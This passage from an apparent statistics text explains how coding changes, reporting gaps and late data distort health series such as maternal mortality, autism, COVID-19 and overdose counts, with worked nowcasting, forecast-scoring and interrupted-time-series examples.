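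CDC's objection is strong on the level of maternal mortality but weaker on the trend. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a review of studies from several countries, pooled four estimates of the share of true maternal deaths that records identified and found it was 61%. If Joseph's method finds 61% of deaths in both periods, the true rates are about 16.7 and 17.0, higher than he reported but still flat. The trend would be wrong only if certifiers had become less likely to write down a pregnancy, which is possible because a doctor who has ticked the box may see no need to repeat the fact. Certificates with a single cause could then be poorly described maternal deaths rather than false ones. This would not so easily explain the rise in cancer deaths.

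Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023*, compared the change in each state after it adopted the checkbox with the change over the same years in states that had not yet done so. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The checkbox raised the recorded rate by an estimated 6.78 deaths per 100,000 births, or 66% of the increase from 2000 to 2019 (95% interval 14% to 117%). The rest of the rise, about 3.5 deaths per 100,000, has an interval of −1.8 to 8.8, so the data are consistent with either no real increase or a considerable one.

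Critics of the checkbox explanation have a reasonable point about the later years. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* notes that half the states had the checkbox by 2007, yet the rate kept rising. The other half were still adopting it, which could explain some of that rise, but the rate also rose from 2018 to 2019, when no state was changing its form. The much larger rise in 2021 was mostly real. When Park and colleagues left out deaths from unspecified causes, which the checkbox affected most, the rate stayed between 6.75 and 10.24 in every year until 2021, when it reached 18.86, and then fell to 10.23 in 2022. Joseph's average over 2018–2021 could not show this temporary rise.

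NCHS changed the counting again in 2023, when it began asking states to verify checkbox entries. It widened the checks in 2024, and about 26% of the records that states verified that year contained errors, according to NCHS's *Maternal Mortality Data*. *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data* (Tsai, 2026) reports official maternal mortality rates of 18.6 for 2023 and 17.9 for 2024. The fall from 32.9 therefore reflects both the end of the pandemic and better checking, and a trend line through the official figures since 2018 would project both effects forward.

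### Autism and its diagnostic criteria

Recorded autism has risen far more than maternal mortality, and over a longer period. Denmark is an unusually good place to test how much of such a rise comes from record-keeping, because it has national registers and made two changes on known dates. In 1994 Danish psychiatrists adopted the broader diagnostic criteria of ICD-10. In 1995 the registers, which had covered only children admitted to hospital, began to include outpatients.

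Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, followed all 677,915 children born alive in Denmark between 1980 and 1991 until the end of 2011. They modelled the hazard, the chance that a child without a diagnosis will receive one at a given moment. Their model allowed each change in the records to raise the hazard from the date it took effect. A child born in 1980 was about 14 when the criteria changed and one born in 1991 was about 3, so the younger children spent far more of their childhood under the new rules. The researchers could then estimate how much of the rise between birth years would remain without the two changes.

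The new criteria alone accounted for 33% of the increase, the outpatient records alone for 42%, and both together for 60%. The separate shares add up to more than 60% because some children would have entered the figures through either change. The intervals are wide, running from 33% to 87% for the combined share and starting at zero for the criteria alone. According to Live Science's *Autism's Rise*, 95% of the 3,956 children with a diagnosis entered the records after 1995, so there were few earlier diagnoses to compare with.

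The Danish researchers said that scientists should keep looking for the causes of the other 40%, the part that the two dated changes do not explain. It may include a true rise in autism, as well as growing awareness among parents and teachers, which the model could not separate because it has no specific date. The model could also overstate the effect of record-keeping, because it attributes to it anything else that increased diagnoses in 1994 and 1995.

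The latest US estimate is that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds (3.2%) had autism in 2022, up from 1 in 36 in 2020 and 1 in 150 in 2000, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Raises Autism Prevalence Estimate* (2025). President Donald Trump called the figure a "horrible statistic" and suspected "something artificial out there", and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., blamed "an environmental toxin", the Daily Herald reported. In its report, the CDC attributed the recent increase to better screening.

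CDC's figures cannot settle the dispute, because the agency finds cases in children's medical and school records instead of examining the children, so it does not count those who have never been assessed. The sites also changed, from 11 areas in 2020 to 16 in 2022, and neither set represents the whole country, as KSL's *Autism rate continues to rise, CDC says* notes. The pandemic had also reduced the number of evaluations. Prevalence in 2022 ranged from about 1% in Laredo, Texas, to more than 5% at the California site, which the Waisman Center (2025), a Wisconsin research institute that runs one of the sites, attributes largely to differences in services and diagnostic practice. If the way cases are identified can differ that much between places in one year, changes in it could easily explain a 16% rise over two years.

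Better evidence came from South Korea in September 2026. Young Shin Kim and colleagues screened more than 62,000 children entering first grade in the city of Goyang for autism, using the same method every year from 2005 to 2017 except 2011, and invited those who screened positive to a clinical assessment. Incidence by age 7 varied between 1.9% and 3.2% with no upward trend, and was 2.6% in the final year, according to Psychiatric News' *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (2026). Only 881 of the 2,077 children who screened positive completed the assessment, and participation in the screening ranged from 60% to 93%, so a modest trend could have gone unnoticed. A rise like the American one, from 0.7% to 3.2% over 22 years, would be hard to miss. The study covers one city and stops in 2017, so it can't rule out a real increase elsewhere or later, but it is the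 strongest sign so far that changes in how cases are counted explain most of the rise.

A change in definition can also lower a figure. In October 2026 CDC estimated that nearly 17% of autistic eight-year-olds had profound autism, down from 27% in its 2023 estimate. A new definition contributed to the drop, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026). That definition requires everyday skills far below the child's age, plus either an IQ below 50 or little or no speech.

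### One day in Hubei

On 13 February 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei reported 14,840 new COVID-19 cases for the previous day, up from 1,638 the day before that. Until then, Hubei had counted only patients with a positive laboratory test, but tests were scarce and missed many infected patients. It now also counted patients whom doctors diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans. These patients made up 13,332 of the new cases. The other 1,508 had positive tests, slightly fewer than the day before.

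The jump combined a pulse with a level shift. Most of the 13,332 patients had been ill for days or weeks, but officials added them all on a single date. The broader definition also raised the share of new patients counted from then on. It would therefore have been wrong to multiply the earlier figures by nine or to treat the spike as a one-day error. Correcting the series means moving each patient back to the date symptoms began, which requires individual records. About a week later the national guidelines dropped the new category, which broke the series a second time.

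This was one of several changes. Tim Tsang, Peng Wu and colleagues (2020, The Lancet Public Health) examined seven successive Chinese case definitions issued between mid-January and early March. They estimated that if the fifth, broadest version had applied from the start, with enough tests available, China would have recorded about 232,000 cases by 20 February (range 161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508. Because the early changes widened the definition while the epidemic was growing, the raw counts also made it seem to spread faster than it did.

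### Hospitals that stopped reporting

A statistical series can break when fewer institutions report, even if its definition stays the same. American hospitals had to report COVID-19 admissions to the federal government from 2020 until the requirement lapsed on 30 April 2024. Reporting was then voluntary for six months, a period that included that summer's entire COVID-19 wave. A new rule made weekly reports on COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) compulsory from 1 November.

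Suppose that 5,000 hospitals report 10,000 admissions in April, but only 2,000 of them report in May, with 5,000 admissions, so the reported total halves. The stable-reporter method compares only the hospitals that reported in both months. If those 2,000 had 5,500 admissions in April, their admissions fell by 9%, and applying that fall to the April total gives an estimate of about 9,100 for all hospitals in May. The method assumes that admissions changed by the same proportion at the hospitals that stopped reporting. If the 2,000 are mostly large hospitals in the North and the summer wave starts in the South, the estimate will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the reported data alone. CDC could check the estimate against COVID-NET, a separate network that tracks COVID-19 admissions in selected counties with about a tenth of the US population.

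In 2025 the interruptions spread to many other federal health datasets. At the end of January, CDC took down a number of them, including its survey of high-school students, to comply with a presidential order on gender. In February a federal judge ordered the government to restore them, but some of the restored files had been altered. In The Lancet, Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim (2025) compared 232 federal health datasets with archived copies and found substantial wording changes in nearly half, mostly "gender" replaced by "sex". Few of the changes were documented in the files. The numbers were the same, but the new labels no longer matched the questions respondents had answered.

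Cuts to staff and programmes did more lasting damage. In April the health department dismissed the team that ran the national household survey on drug use, which the overdose researchers had used to estimate the number of people at risk. In July CDC cut the number of infections that its FoodNet network must track in ten states from eight to two, *Salmonella* and one group of *E. coli*. States may keep tracking the other six, so those series now depend on which states continue. A government shutdown then suspended many routine updates from 1 October to 12 November. Jeremy Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in the Annals of Internal Medicine, found that nearly half of the CDC databases that had been updated at least monthly had paused without explanation by that October. Most of the paused databases covered vaccination.

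A pause in publication does little harm to forecasts if the agency kept collecting data and publishes the missing months later. If the survey itself stops, the data for those months are lost, and if it returns with new staff or a smaller sample, there will be no overlap between the old and new versions from which to measure the difference.

### Google Flu Trends

The changes described so far left some public record, but Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, broke without anyone announcing that the series had changed. CDC publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness after a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers tested 50 million common search terms against several years of these figures, kept the 45 that matched best, and used the volume of those searches to estimate the share with a delay of one day.

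Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and Google revised the model. Its estimates were then too high. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates were above CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double CDC's figures. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate.

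Search volume is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest:

flu searches = people with flu × searches per person with flu

The second factor corresponds to ascertainment, and it can change for reasons unrelated to influenza. Lazer and colleagues pointed out that Google began suggesting additional search terms in 2011 and began offering possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" in 2012. Both changes probably increased searches per ill person. Google reported them as improvements to its search engine, and nobody adjusted the flu estimates. Other possible causes are heavy news coverage of a bad flu season and chance, since some of 50 million terms will match a few winters' flu curves by accident. Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders could not determine how much each cause contributed. It stopped publishing the estimates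 in 2015.

The error was discovered because CDC continued its slower series alongside the proxy. Lazer and colleagues also found that combining the two gave better estimates than either alone. If CDC had dropped its doctors' reports because searches were faster and cheaper, the drift would have looked like a real change in influenza.

### Repairing a broken series

When nobody has coded the same records twice, analysts can try to estimate the size of a break from the series itself. They add a dummy variable, which is 0 before the change and 1 after it:

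y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + error

Here a + b × t is the underlying trend, D(t) is the dummy, and c is the size of the jump. To forecast, the analyst keeps c and extends the trend. But c also includes the effect of anything else that happened at the same date. For Alzheimer's disease in 1999, a dummy would attribute almost the whole 96% jump to the new codes. Coding by both systems shows that the new codes raised the count by about 69%, with a real or reported rise of about 16% on top of that.

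If a change is phased in, the analyst can replace the 0 and 1 with the share of the population covered, as in the checkbox formula. This works if the new rule has the same effect everywhere and takes effect immediately, which is doubtful when doctors need time to learn a form. If a change alters the slope, the equation needs another term that grows with each year after the change. The analyst then needs several years of new data to estimate the slope reliably, but forecasters want their next figure right away.

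| Repair | What it requires | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge coding | Original records coded under both rules | The double-coded sample resembles all records | The software rejects the difficult cases, as with maternal deaths |
| Splicing with one ratio | A comparability ratio | The ratio holds in other years and groups | The merged categories grow at different rates, as with Alzheimer's disease |
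| Dummy variable | A known date and data on both sides | Nothing else changed the level at that date | The change is phased in, alters the slope or coincides with a real event |
| Stable reporters | Figures for each institution or place | Those that stopped would have moved like those that stayed | Dropping out is linked to the disease, the region or the size of the hospital |
| Overlapping systems | Both systems running for a time | The old system stays the same during the overlap | Staff neglect the old system, or the overlap is too short to include a full season |

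An overlap is the most reliable of these repairs because it can show a change in slope as well as in level, but the agency has to plan and pay for it before the switch. If no repair is credible, a forecaster can discard the data from before the break. This removes the error but also most of the evidence, and the short series that remains gives very wide prediction intervals.

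## Late and revised figures

Unlike a change of codes, which breaks a series once on a recorded date, late reporting distorts the latest points every time an agency publishes the series, and most extrapolations start from those points. When CDC updated its overdose figures in January 2026, Massachusetts had reported 1,904 deaths for the year to August 2024 and 1,096 for the year to August 2025, a fall of 42%. CDC expected the state to report another 467 deaths for the later year, which would reduce the fall to 18%, according to Filter's *Delayed CDC Data Show the Drop in Overdose Deaths Has Slowed Down*.

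### Why the latest points are too low

Recent figures are usually too low because some reports have not arrived. A coroner may be waiting for toxicology results, a hospital may not have sent its weekly return, or a state office may have a backlog. Some revisions lower the count, as when an agency removes duplicates or moves a death to another cause, but for recent dates the missing reports usually have a larger effect.

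Suppose a disease kills exactly 100 people every week. At the end of week 10 the statistical office has all the reports for weeks 1 to 7, but only 95% of those for week 8, 80% for week 9 and 50% for week 10. The published series therefore ends 100, 95, 80, 50. A straight line fitted to all ten figures falls by 3.7 deaths a week and forecasts 61 deaths for week 14, when the true figure is still 100. A random walk with drift falls by 5.6 a week and forecasts 28.

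A week later the count for week 8 is complete, but week 11 stands at 50, so the series still ends in a decline. The missing reports can hide the growth in a growing epidemic, and they exaggerate the fall in a shrinking one. With data through week 10, the forecaster could remove this bias by discarding the last three weeks. But a forecast for week 14 would then have to reach seven weeks ahead instead of four, and it would ignore the 50 reports from week 10, which are useful to anyone who knows what share normally arrives in the first week.

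### A reporting triangle worked by hand

A nowcast is an estimate of the present or recent past that corrects for reports that have not yet arrived. The simplest method arranges the reports in a reporting triangle, with a row for each week of events and a column for each reporting delay. The table shows invented hospital admissions, all of which reach the statistical office within two weeks.

| Week of admission | Reported in the same week | Reported one week later | Reported two weeks later | Total so far |
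|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 30 | 19 | 100 |
| 2 | 59 | 36 | 25 | 120 |
| 3 | 70 | 42 | 28 | 140 |
| 4 | 80 | 48 | – | 128 |
| 5 | 90 | – | – | 90 |

Analysts build such a table from successive vintages, because the difference between this week's file and last week's shows which reports have just arrived. The last column suggests that admissions peaked in week 3. The nowcast checks this against how earlier weeks filled up:

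1. Weeks 1 to 4 have all had at least one extra week of reporting. Together they had 260 reports at first and 416 a week later, so counts grow by a factor of 416 ÷ 260 = 1.6 in the first week of waiting.
2. Weeks 1 to 3 have had two extra weeks. Together they went from 288 reports to 360, a factor of 1.25.
3. Week 4 still has the second step to come, so its nowcast is 128 × 1.25 = 160.
4. Week 5 has both steps to come, so its nowcast is 90 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 180.

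The corrected series is 100, 120, 140, 160, 180, and admissions are still rising by 20 a week. A random walk with drift forecasts 200 admissions for week 6 from the corrected series and about 88 from the raw one. Insurers call this correction the chain ladder and use it to estimate the cost of accidents that customers have not yet reported.

The nowcast for week 5 is based on 90 reports, estimated from the two factors to be half of the total. Even if each admission had exactly a 50% chance of being reported promptly, random variation would make the nowcast uncertain by about ±27, a range of roughly 153 to 207. For week 4, with 80% of reports in, the uncertainty is only about ±12.

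A change in reporting speed causes larger errors. If 50% of admissions are normally reported in the same week, 90 reports imply 180 admissions. If holidays cut that share to 40%, they imply 225. If a new electronic system raises it to 60%, they imply 150, and the outbreak may have peaked after all. As before, recorded events equal true events multiplied by the share recorded, which here rises as late reports arrive. Estimating the same-week share from the reporting triangle requires assuming that this week's reports will arrive at the same pace as those of earlier weeks.

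### Bayesian nowcasts

Bayesian versions keep the triangle but treat both the epidemic and the delays as uncertain. They start from

expected reports for week t at delay d = λ(t) × p(d)

where λ(t) is the expected number of events in week t and p(d) is the share of reports that arrive with delay d. The shares add up to 1. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (2020), by Sarah McGough and colleagues, adds the assumption that the logarithm of λ follows a random walk, so each week is probably close to the one before. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of λ and p that are compatible with the filled cells, and fills in the empty cells for each. The spread of the resulting totals gives the prediction interval.

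The random walk steadies the estimate when few reports are in. In the example, suppose the model predicts about 160 for week 5, the same as week 4, with a standard deviation of 20, while the 90 reports imply 180 with a standard deviation of about 13. Weighting each figure by its precision gives about 174. The random walk also makes the nowcast lag behind a sudden fall or surge in admissions until more reports arrive.

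Reporting delays can also change during an outbreak, often because of it. Michael Höhle and Matthias an der Heiden (2014) developed a Bayesian nowcast for the severe kidney complication that followed an E. coli epidemic in Germany in 2011. They found that intervention measures had changed the reporting delays, so they let the delays vary over time in their model. This requires enough data, because the model must estimate the new delays from the same few recent reports that it corrects.

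### Eight methods on German hospital data

Germany's COVID-19 hospitalisation figures were very hard to correct for delays because the official seven-day rate assigned each patient to the date on which a health office had registered the infection, not the date of admission. A person whose infection was registered on 1 December and who entered hospital on 12 December counted towards 1 December. The figure for any day would therefore have kept rising for weeks even if hospitals had reported every admission immediately. Governments had linked restrictions to thresholds of this rate, so an uncorrected figure could make a region appear to be below a threshold it had already crossed.

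Daniel Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, compared eight methods run by independent teams, following a study plan registered in advance. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, the methods produced estimates, with ranges, for that day and the 28 days before it. The organisers combined these estimates into ensembles by taking the mean or the median.

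The methods removed a large part of the bias. But most teams underestimated how many reports arrive very late, so their nowcasts were still slightly too low, and almost all the ranges were too narrow. In the invented triangle, for example, if 5% of admissions reached the office after the two-week limit, they would not appear in any row, and every nowcast would miss them.

The method that performed best on average over all 29 days also used the number of new COVID-19 cases and allowed for longer delays than the others. For the latest days, which matter most to decision makers, the mean of all the submissions was best. Averaging probably helps there because few reports are in, so each team's result depends heavily on its own assumptions.

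### How CDC scales up overdose counts

CDC does not build a full triangle for overdose deaths. It estimates how complete a count is and divides by that share. CDC's *Method to Adjust Provisional Counts of Drug Overdose Deaths for Underreporting* (2018) describes how its statisticians compared weekly snapshots of the mortality database with the final files for 2015 and 2016. For each state and each twelve-month period they calculated the completeness, the provisional count as a percentage of the final one, and fitted a regression:

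completeness = 100.5 + month term − 16.8 × percentage of records pending

The month term depends on the month in which the period ends. It is zero for January, −1.0 for July and −1.5 for August. "Records pending" are death certificates of all kinds whose manner of death is still "pending investigation". The published estimate is then

predicted count = reported count × (1 ÷ completeness)

with completeness written as a proportion. For a year ending in July with 0.3% of records pending, completeness is 100.5 − 1.0 − 5.0 = 94.5%, and the multiplication factor is 1.06. A reported count of 60,000 becomes about 63,500. With 1% pending, completeness drops to 82.7%, and the same 60,000 becomes about 72,600.

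One percentage point of pending records can leave 17% of overdose deaths uncounted because overdoses make up a much larger share of unexplained deaths than of all deaths. In 2024 one per cent of all American deaths was about 31,000, and 17% of overdose deaths was about 13,000. For that year, the coefficient implies that roughly four in ten pending records turn out to be overdoses.

CDC uses twelve-month totals partly because incomplete recent counts affect them less. Counts of overdose deaths were on average 83% complete after six months, while twelve-month totals were 93% to 98% complete nationally, since most of the months in them were older. CDC still warned that unadjusted totals could appear to level off or decline purely because the newest months were the least complete.

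The statisticians tested the method on the year to January 2017. Six months after that year ended, the reported count was 63,295 and the predicted count was 66,158. By April 2018 the reported count had risen to 65,392. The earlier reported count was 3.2% below this figure, and the prediction was 1.2% above it. Errors were larger in some states. Connecticut had almost no pending records, but its predicted count of 935 deaths was below the later count of 985. Some jurisdictions don't send in a certificate until they have settled the cause of death, and the formula cannot detect that kind of delay. Utah's predicted count of 764 was 19% above the later count of 640, but the later count was probably too low because Utah still had many pending records.

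CDC did not give each state its own term in the formula because a state's delays vary from year to year and may come from a single computer failure. In February 2022, CDC cut the waiting time from six months to four after finding that the national estimates differed by less than 0.2% between the two.

### When completeness is not what the model expects

Suppose 80,000 people die of overdoses in a year and 76,000 of the deaths, or 95%, are in the database when CDC makes its estimate. If the regression, fitted to years when reporting was slower, predicts 90% completeness, the estimate is 76,000 ÷ 0.90 = 84,444, which is 5.6% too high.

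Such an error can reverse a trend. If 82,000 people died the year before, deaths fell by 2,000, but the estimate shows a rise of 2,444. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If only 72,000 deaths have been reported and the model assumes 95% completeness, the estimate is about 75,800, and the fall looks about three times as large as it was. In both cases the count of deaths reported so far is correct, and the error comes entirely from the assumed completeness.

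CDC warned in 2018 that rapid improvements or declines in reporting could widen the gap between predicted and final counts, and that it would need to update the model every year. But each update can only use years with final data. According to CDC, the factors have been based on final 2024 data since April 2026, so CDC is applying the reporting speed of 2024 to deaths in 2025 and 2026.

### The spike of January 2025

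CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease Almost 27% in 2024* (2025), published in May, gives estimates of 110,037 deaths for 2023 and 80,391 for 2024. Four weeks later, on 11 June, CDC estimated 82,138 deaths for the twelve months to January 2025, according to a notice in its *Data Resources*.

Michigan Public's *New Report* (2025), an NPR story, reported that street drug deaths appeared to be rising for the first time in more than a year, by roughly 1,400. The CDC told NPR that the figures suggested more overdose deaths in January 2025 than in January 2024. Keith Humphreys, one of the researchers who had linked the earlier decline to the fading of the pandemic, said that if the rise was not a blip, the decline was more likely a "one-off event". Nabarun Dasgupta noted that most of the country was still improving and that the increase came mainly from Texas, Arizona, California and Washington.

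The rise of 1,400 deaths is the difference between the totals for the year to December 2024 and the year to January 2025. Those years share eleven months, so the rise means 1,400 more deaths in January 2025 than in January 2024, about a fifth of an average month's deaths at the time. Each total is so large that an error of less than 2% in its factor is enough to produce the whole rise. CDC's formula gives each ending month its own term, so neighbouring totals have different factors.

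The published figures were not directly comparable because, as CDC warned in its notice, each release updates all earlier estimates. June's figure of 82,138 was 1,747 higher than May's 80,391, but about 350 of that difference must have come from the June release raising the total for 2024. The notice also gave the fall from the previous year as nearly 26%, which contradicted the impression of a reversal.

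By the January 2026 release, the estimate for the year to January 2025 had dropped to 79,896, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *US overdose deaths continue to decline*. This was 2,242 below the headline figure from the June release. The year-on-year fall hardly changed, at 25.3%, because the June release had also overestimated the previous year, and the two errors largely cancelled. A year-on-year comparison was therefore far safer than one between successive monthly releases.

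In April 2026 Lori Ann Post and colleagues published an analysis of the episode in the American Journal of Public Health. They compared the counts with successive versions of CDC's model and concluded that the spike was an artefact of the modelling. The following details come from *Northwestern Study Reveals 2025 Drug Overdose Spike Illusion in AJPH*, a summary on an academic jobs website. CDC revised the model in February 2025 and again in July. The February version's estimate for the year to January 2025 was 3,255 deaths higher than the 78,883 that Post's team counted, and it overestimated deaths in early 2024 by 5,388. The July version, which used data back to 2015, came much closer to the counts.

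Northwestern University's *Reported 2025 drug overdose ‘spike’ was an illusion, new study finds* attributes the error to training on 2022 and 2023, when it says deaths were accelerating. This is hard to reconcile with the joinpoint analysis by Post and colleagues, in which the death rate barely changed from October 2021 to August 2023. Moreover, CDC's published formula uses only the ending month and the pending share. It does not extrapolate deaths, so growth in deaths could affect the estimate only by changing completeness.

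Growth lowers the completeness of a total because the newest months, which are the least complete, make up more of it, but the effect is small. If the last three months are 90%, 80% and 60% complete, going from 2% monthly growth to 2% monthly decline raises the completeness of a twelve-month total by about one percentage point, or 900 deaths in 80,000. A more likely explanation for most of the error is that death records were arriving faster than in the training years, perhaps because coroners and laboratories had fewer overdoses to investigate. Checking this would require completeness figures for each year.

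Post rejected the suspicion that officials had manipulated the numbers, saying "This was not politics", and noted that no administration had a clear incentive to inflate them. In *The Vital Statistics Rapid Release Program Responds*, CDC statisticians Ahmad, Anderson and colleagues (2026) answered an editorial on the provisional data in the same journal in May. They explained how they produce the estimates and what users need to understand about them.

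### One period, several totals

The estimates for several overdose periods moved by 1% or more after CDC first published them:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 107,543 (May 2024) | 110,037 (May 2025) | 105,007 (final) |
| Year to August 2023, the peak | 114,664 (June 2025) | 112,996 (January 2026) | 112,418 (2026) |
| 2024 | 80,391 (May 2025) | 81,313 (May 2026) | 79,384 (final) |
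| Year to January 2025 | 82,138 (June 2025) | 79,896 (January 2026) | – |

The first estimate for 2023 comes from CDC (2024). For the peak in the January 2026 release, Filter gives 111,451 as "predicted" and 112,996 as "reported". These labels are probably swapped, since the adjustment is meant to raise the reported count.

These revisions are small compared with the decline, but large enough to confuse anyone who mixes figures from different releases. Deaths fell by 26.9% in 2024 if the figures for both years come from the May 2025 release, and by 24.4% if both come from final files. Comparing the final figure for 2024 with the May 2025 estimate for 2023 gives a fall of 27.9%, which appears in no single release.

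The predicted counts also stay above the final ones for reasons unrelated to delay. They include deaths of foreign residents, which add 400 to 500 a year. CDC also scales up the counts for closed years slightly, because some records in the final file are still pending and an unknown number of them are overdoses. Without this adjustment, the series would jump where final data end and provisional data begin. The predicted count for a closed year can still change when CDC revises its adjustment factors, so a forecaster needs to save the predicted counts as well as the reported ones.

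### Testing forecasts on figures that did not exist yet

Researchers often test a forecasting method by applying it to a past season and comparing its forecasts with what happened. If they use today's version of the data, the forecasts draw on figures that no forecaster had at the time, which statisticians call information leakage.

The reporting triangle shows how much the leak can exaggerate a model's accuracy. Suppose admissions actually reached 200 in week 6. A random walk with drift, fitted in week 5 to the raw totals, would have forecast 88. Fitted a month later to the completed figures for the same five weeks, it forecasts exactly 200. A researcher who compared the second forecast with those other teams had made in week 5 would credit the random walk with an advantage that came from the completed figures.

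The usual measure in such comparisons is the weighted interval score (WIS), which judges forecasts given as ranges. Each range earns an interval score:

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside it

Here α is the probability that the range leaves out, 0.2 for an 80% range. Suppose a forecast has a median of 110 and an 80% range from 90 to 130. If 120 people are admitted, the interval score is 40. If 150 are admitted, it is 40 + 10 × 20 = 240. The WIS combines the scores of all the ranges with the error of the median. With this single range it is

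WIS = (½ × error of the median + α/2 × interval score) ÷ 1.5

which gives 6 in the first case and about 29 in the second. A lower score is better. A forecaster can't improve it much by publishing very wide ranges, because width counts against the forecast, or very narrow ones, because misses cost so much.

### Google's forecasting system

In 2026 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google published a paper in Nature on Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), an AI system that writes scientific software. A language model writes a program, the system scores it on a measurable target, and a search procedure selects which versions the model develops further. In one of six case studies, ERA wrote programs to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three.

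The benchmark was the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts that research teams submit every week to a public platform called a Forecast Hub. Over the 2024/25 season, the ensemble had a mean weighted interval score (WIS) of 29.1, and Google's retrospective forecasts scored 25.9, which is 11% better. The researchers attributed the improvement to greater accuracy and ruled out statistical artefacts.

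Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, disputed this, using files that Google's team shared with them. The Google forecasts started from consolidated data, while the teams behind the CDC ensemble worked with the figures available each week. Bracher and Funk grouped the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much CDC later revised the last data point available to a forecaster. They compared the two sets of forecasts within each group using a ratio, where 1 means equal accuracy and a value below 1 favours Google.

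| Later revision of the last data point | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS ÷ CDC ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's system scored 31% better than the ensemble where CDC revised the last data point by more than a quarter, but had no advantage where the data hardly changed. The nine state-weeks with the largest absolute revisions, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for 20% of the difference between the two, with a mean WIS of 88 for Google and 189 for the ensemble. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the difference. Reports are especially unreliable over the holidays, and that week Google's mean score was 49 against the ensemble's 73.

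Bracher and Funk concluded that leakage explained virtually the entire gain. The evidence for a large leak is strong, but their conclusion may be slightly overstated. Sorting cases by the size of the revision is a less direct test than rerunning the system on the original vintages. Weeks with large revisions are also harder to forecast, so a better method might gain most in them even without a leak. In the three-fifths of cases with revisions of 10% or less, Google's forecasts were still 6% better overall. Small revisions leak information too, so the true advantage that season was probably between zero and a few per cent. Bracher and Funk called it impressive that the system had matched the ensemble.

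For the 2025/26 season, Google revised the system to combine several of its models instead of selecting one, and submitted forecasts to the hubs before the outcomes were known. The system topped the leader boards for all three diseases it covered. This result does not validate the 11% figure, because both the method and the season were different. It is much better evidence of forecasting skill, though, since the forecasts could not have used data revised later. Relative performance in the hubs can change markedly over time, so the lead may not last.

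### Archives and prospective tests

A retrospective test can be fair if the researcher uses the data as they stood on each forecast date, which is possible only if somebody saved them. NCHS has kept weekly snapshots of its mortality database since late 2014 and needed them to measure how complete its overdose counts were. Alex Reinhart and colleagues (2021) described an open repository that returns COVID-19 data as they stood on a chosen past date. EpiBenchmark, a software tool released in 2026, retrieves old versions of the data and freezes them so that teams can score their methods on identical data.

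If nobody saved earlier versions of the data, analysts can sometimes reconstruct them from records that give the dates of both the event and the report. They exclude every record that arrived after the forecast date and count the rest. This corrects for late reports but not for reclassifications, because a record that an agency has since moved to another cause has only its current code. An archive also has to preserve the method, since the February and July 2025 versions of CDC's model gave different estimates from similar death records. For that reason, Post and colleagues asked for advance notice of changes in method and clear documentation of revisions.

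Bracher and Funk recommend testing prospectively whenever possible, with forecasts submitted before the outcome exists. Prospective testing also prevents a second kind of leakage that matters for AI systems, since a language model's training text may include accounts of past seasons. But it is slow, because collecting a winter's forecasts takes the whole winter, and a developer who changes the method halfway through has to start again.

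The organisers also have to decide in advance which version of the figures to score methods against. German hospitalisation figures took weeks or months to settle. A method that ignores long delays will look accurate if the organisers use the figures published four weeks later, but biased if they use those published four months later.

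## Estimating a policy's effect and building it into a projection

A single series of health statistics is not enough to determine whether a new law made a difference, even when the latest figures are complete. Knowing when the law took effect and having a comparison population can rule out some other explanations. Planners can use the resulting estimate to project the effects of policies that have not yet begun.

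### The interrupted time series model

An interrupted time series study estimates a policy's effect from the change in a series at the date the policy began. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the standard equation, which in its corrected form is

Y(t) = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × X(t) + β3 × (t − t0) × X(t) + error

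Here t0 is the policy's start date, and X(t) is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. β0 is the starting level, β1 the slope before the policy, β2 the change in level at the start date and β3 the change in slope after it. Without the β3 term, this is the dummy-variable equation that analysts use to adjust for a coding break.

Suppose monthly deaths start at 100 and rise by 1 a month. A policy begins in month 24, and deaths drop by 10 at once, then rise by 0.5 a month. Then β2 is −10 and β3 is −0.5. In month 36 the old trend gives 136 deaths and the new line gives 120, so the estimated effect that month is 16 fewer deaths, 10 from the step and 6 from the slope.

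The equation is easy to get wrong. Lopez Bernal and colleagues' 2020 *Corrigendum* replaced a version that multiplied X(t) by t instead of t − t0. Both versions give the same line, but in the earlier one β2 is the gap at month 0 between the pre-policy and post-policy lines. In the example, β2 would be +2, and a reader who mistook it for the step would conclude that the policy had raised deaths.

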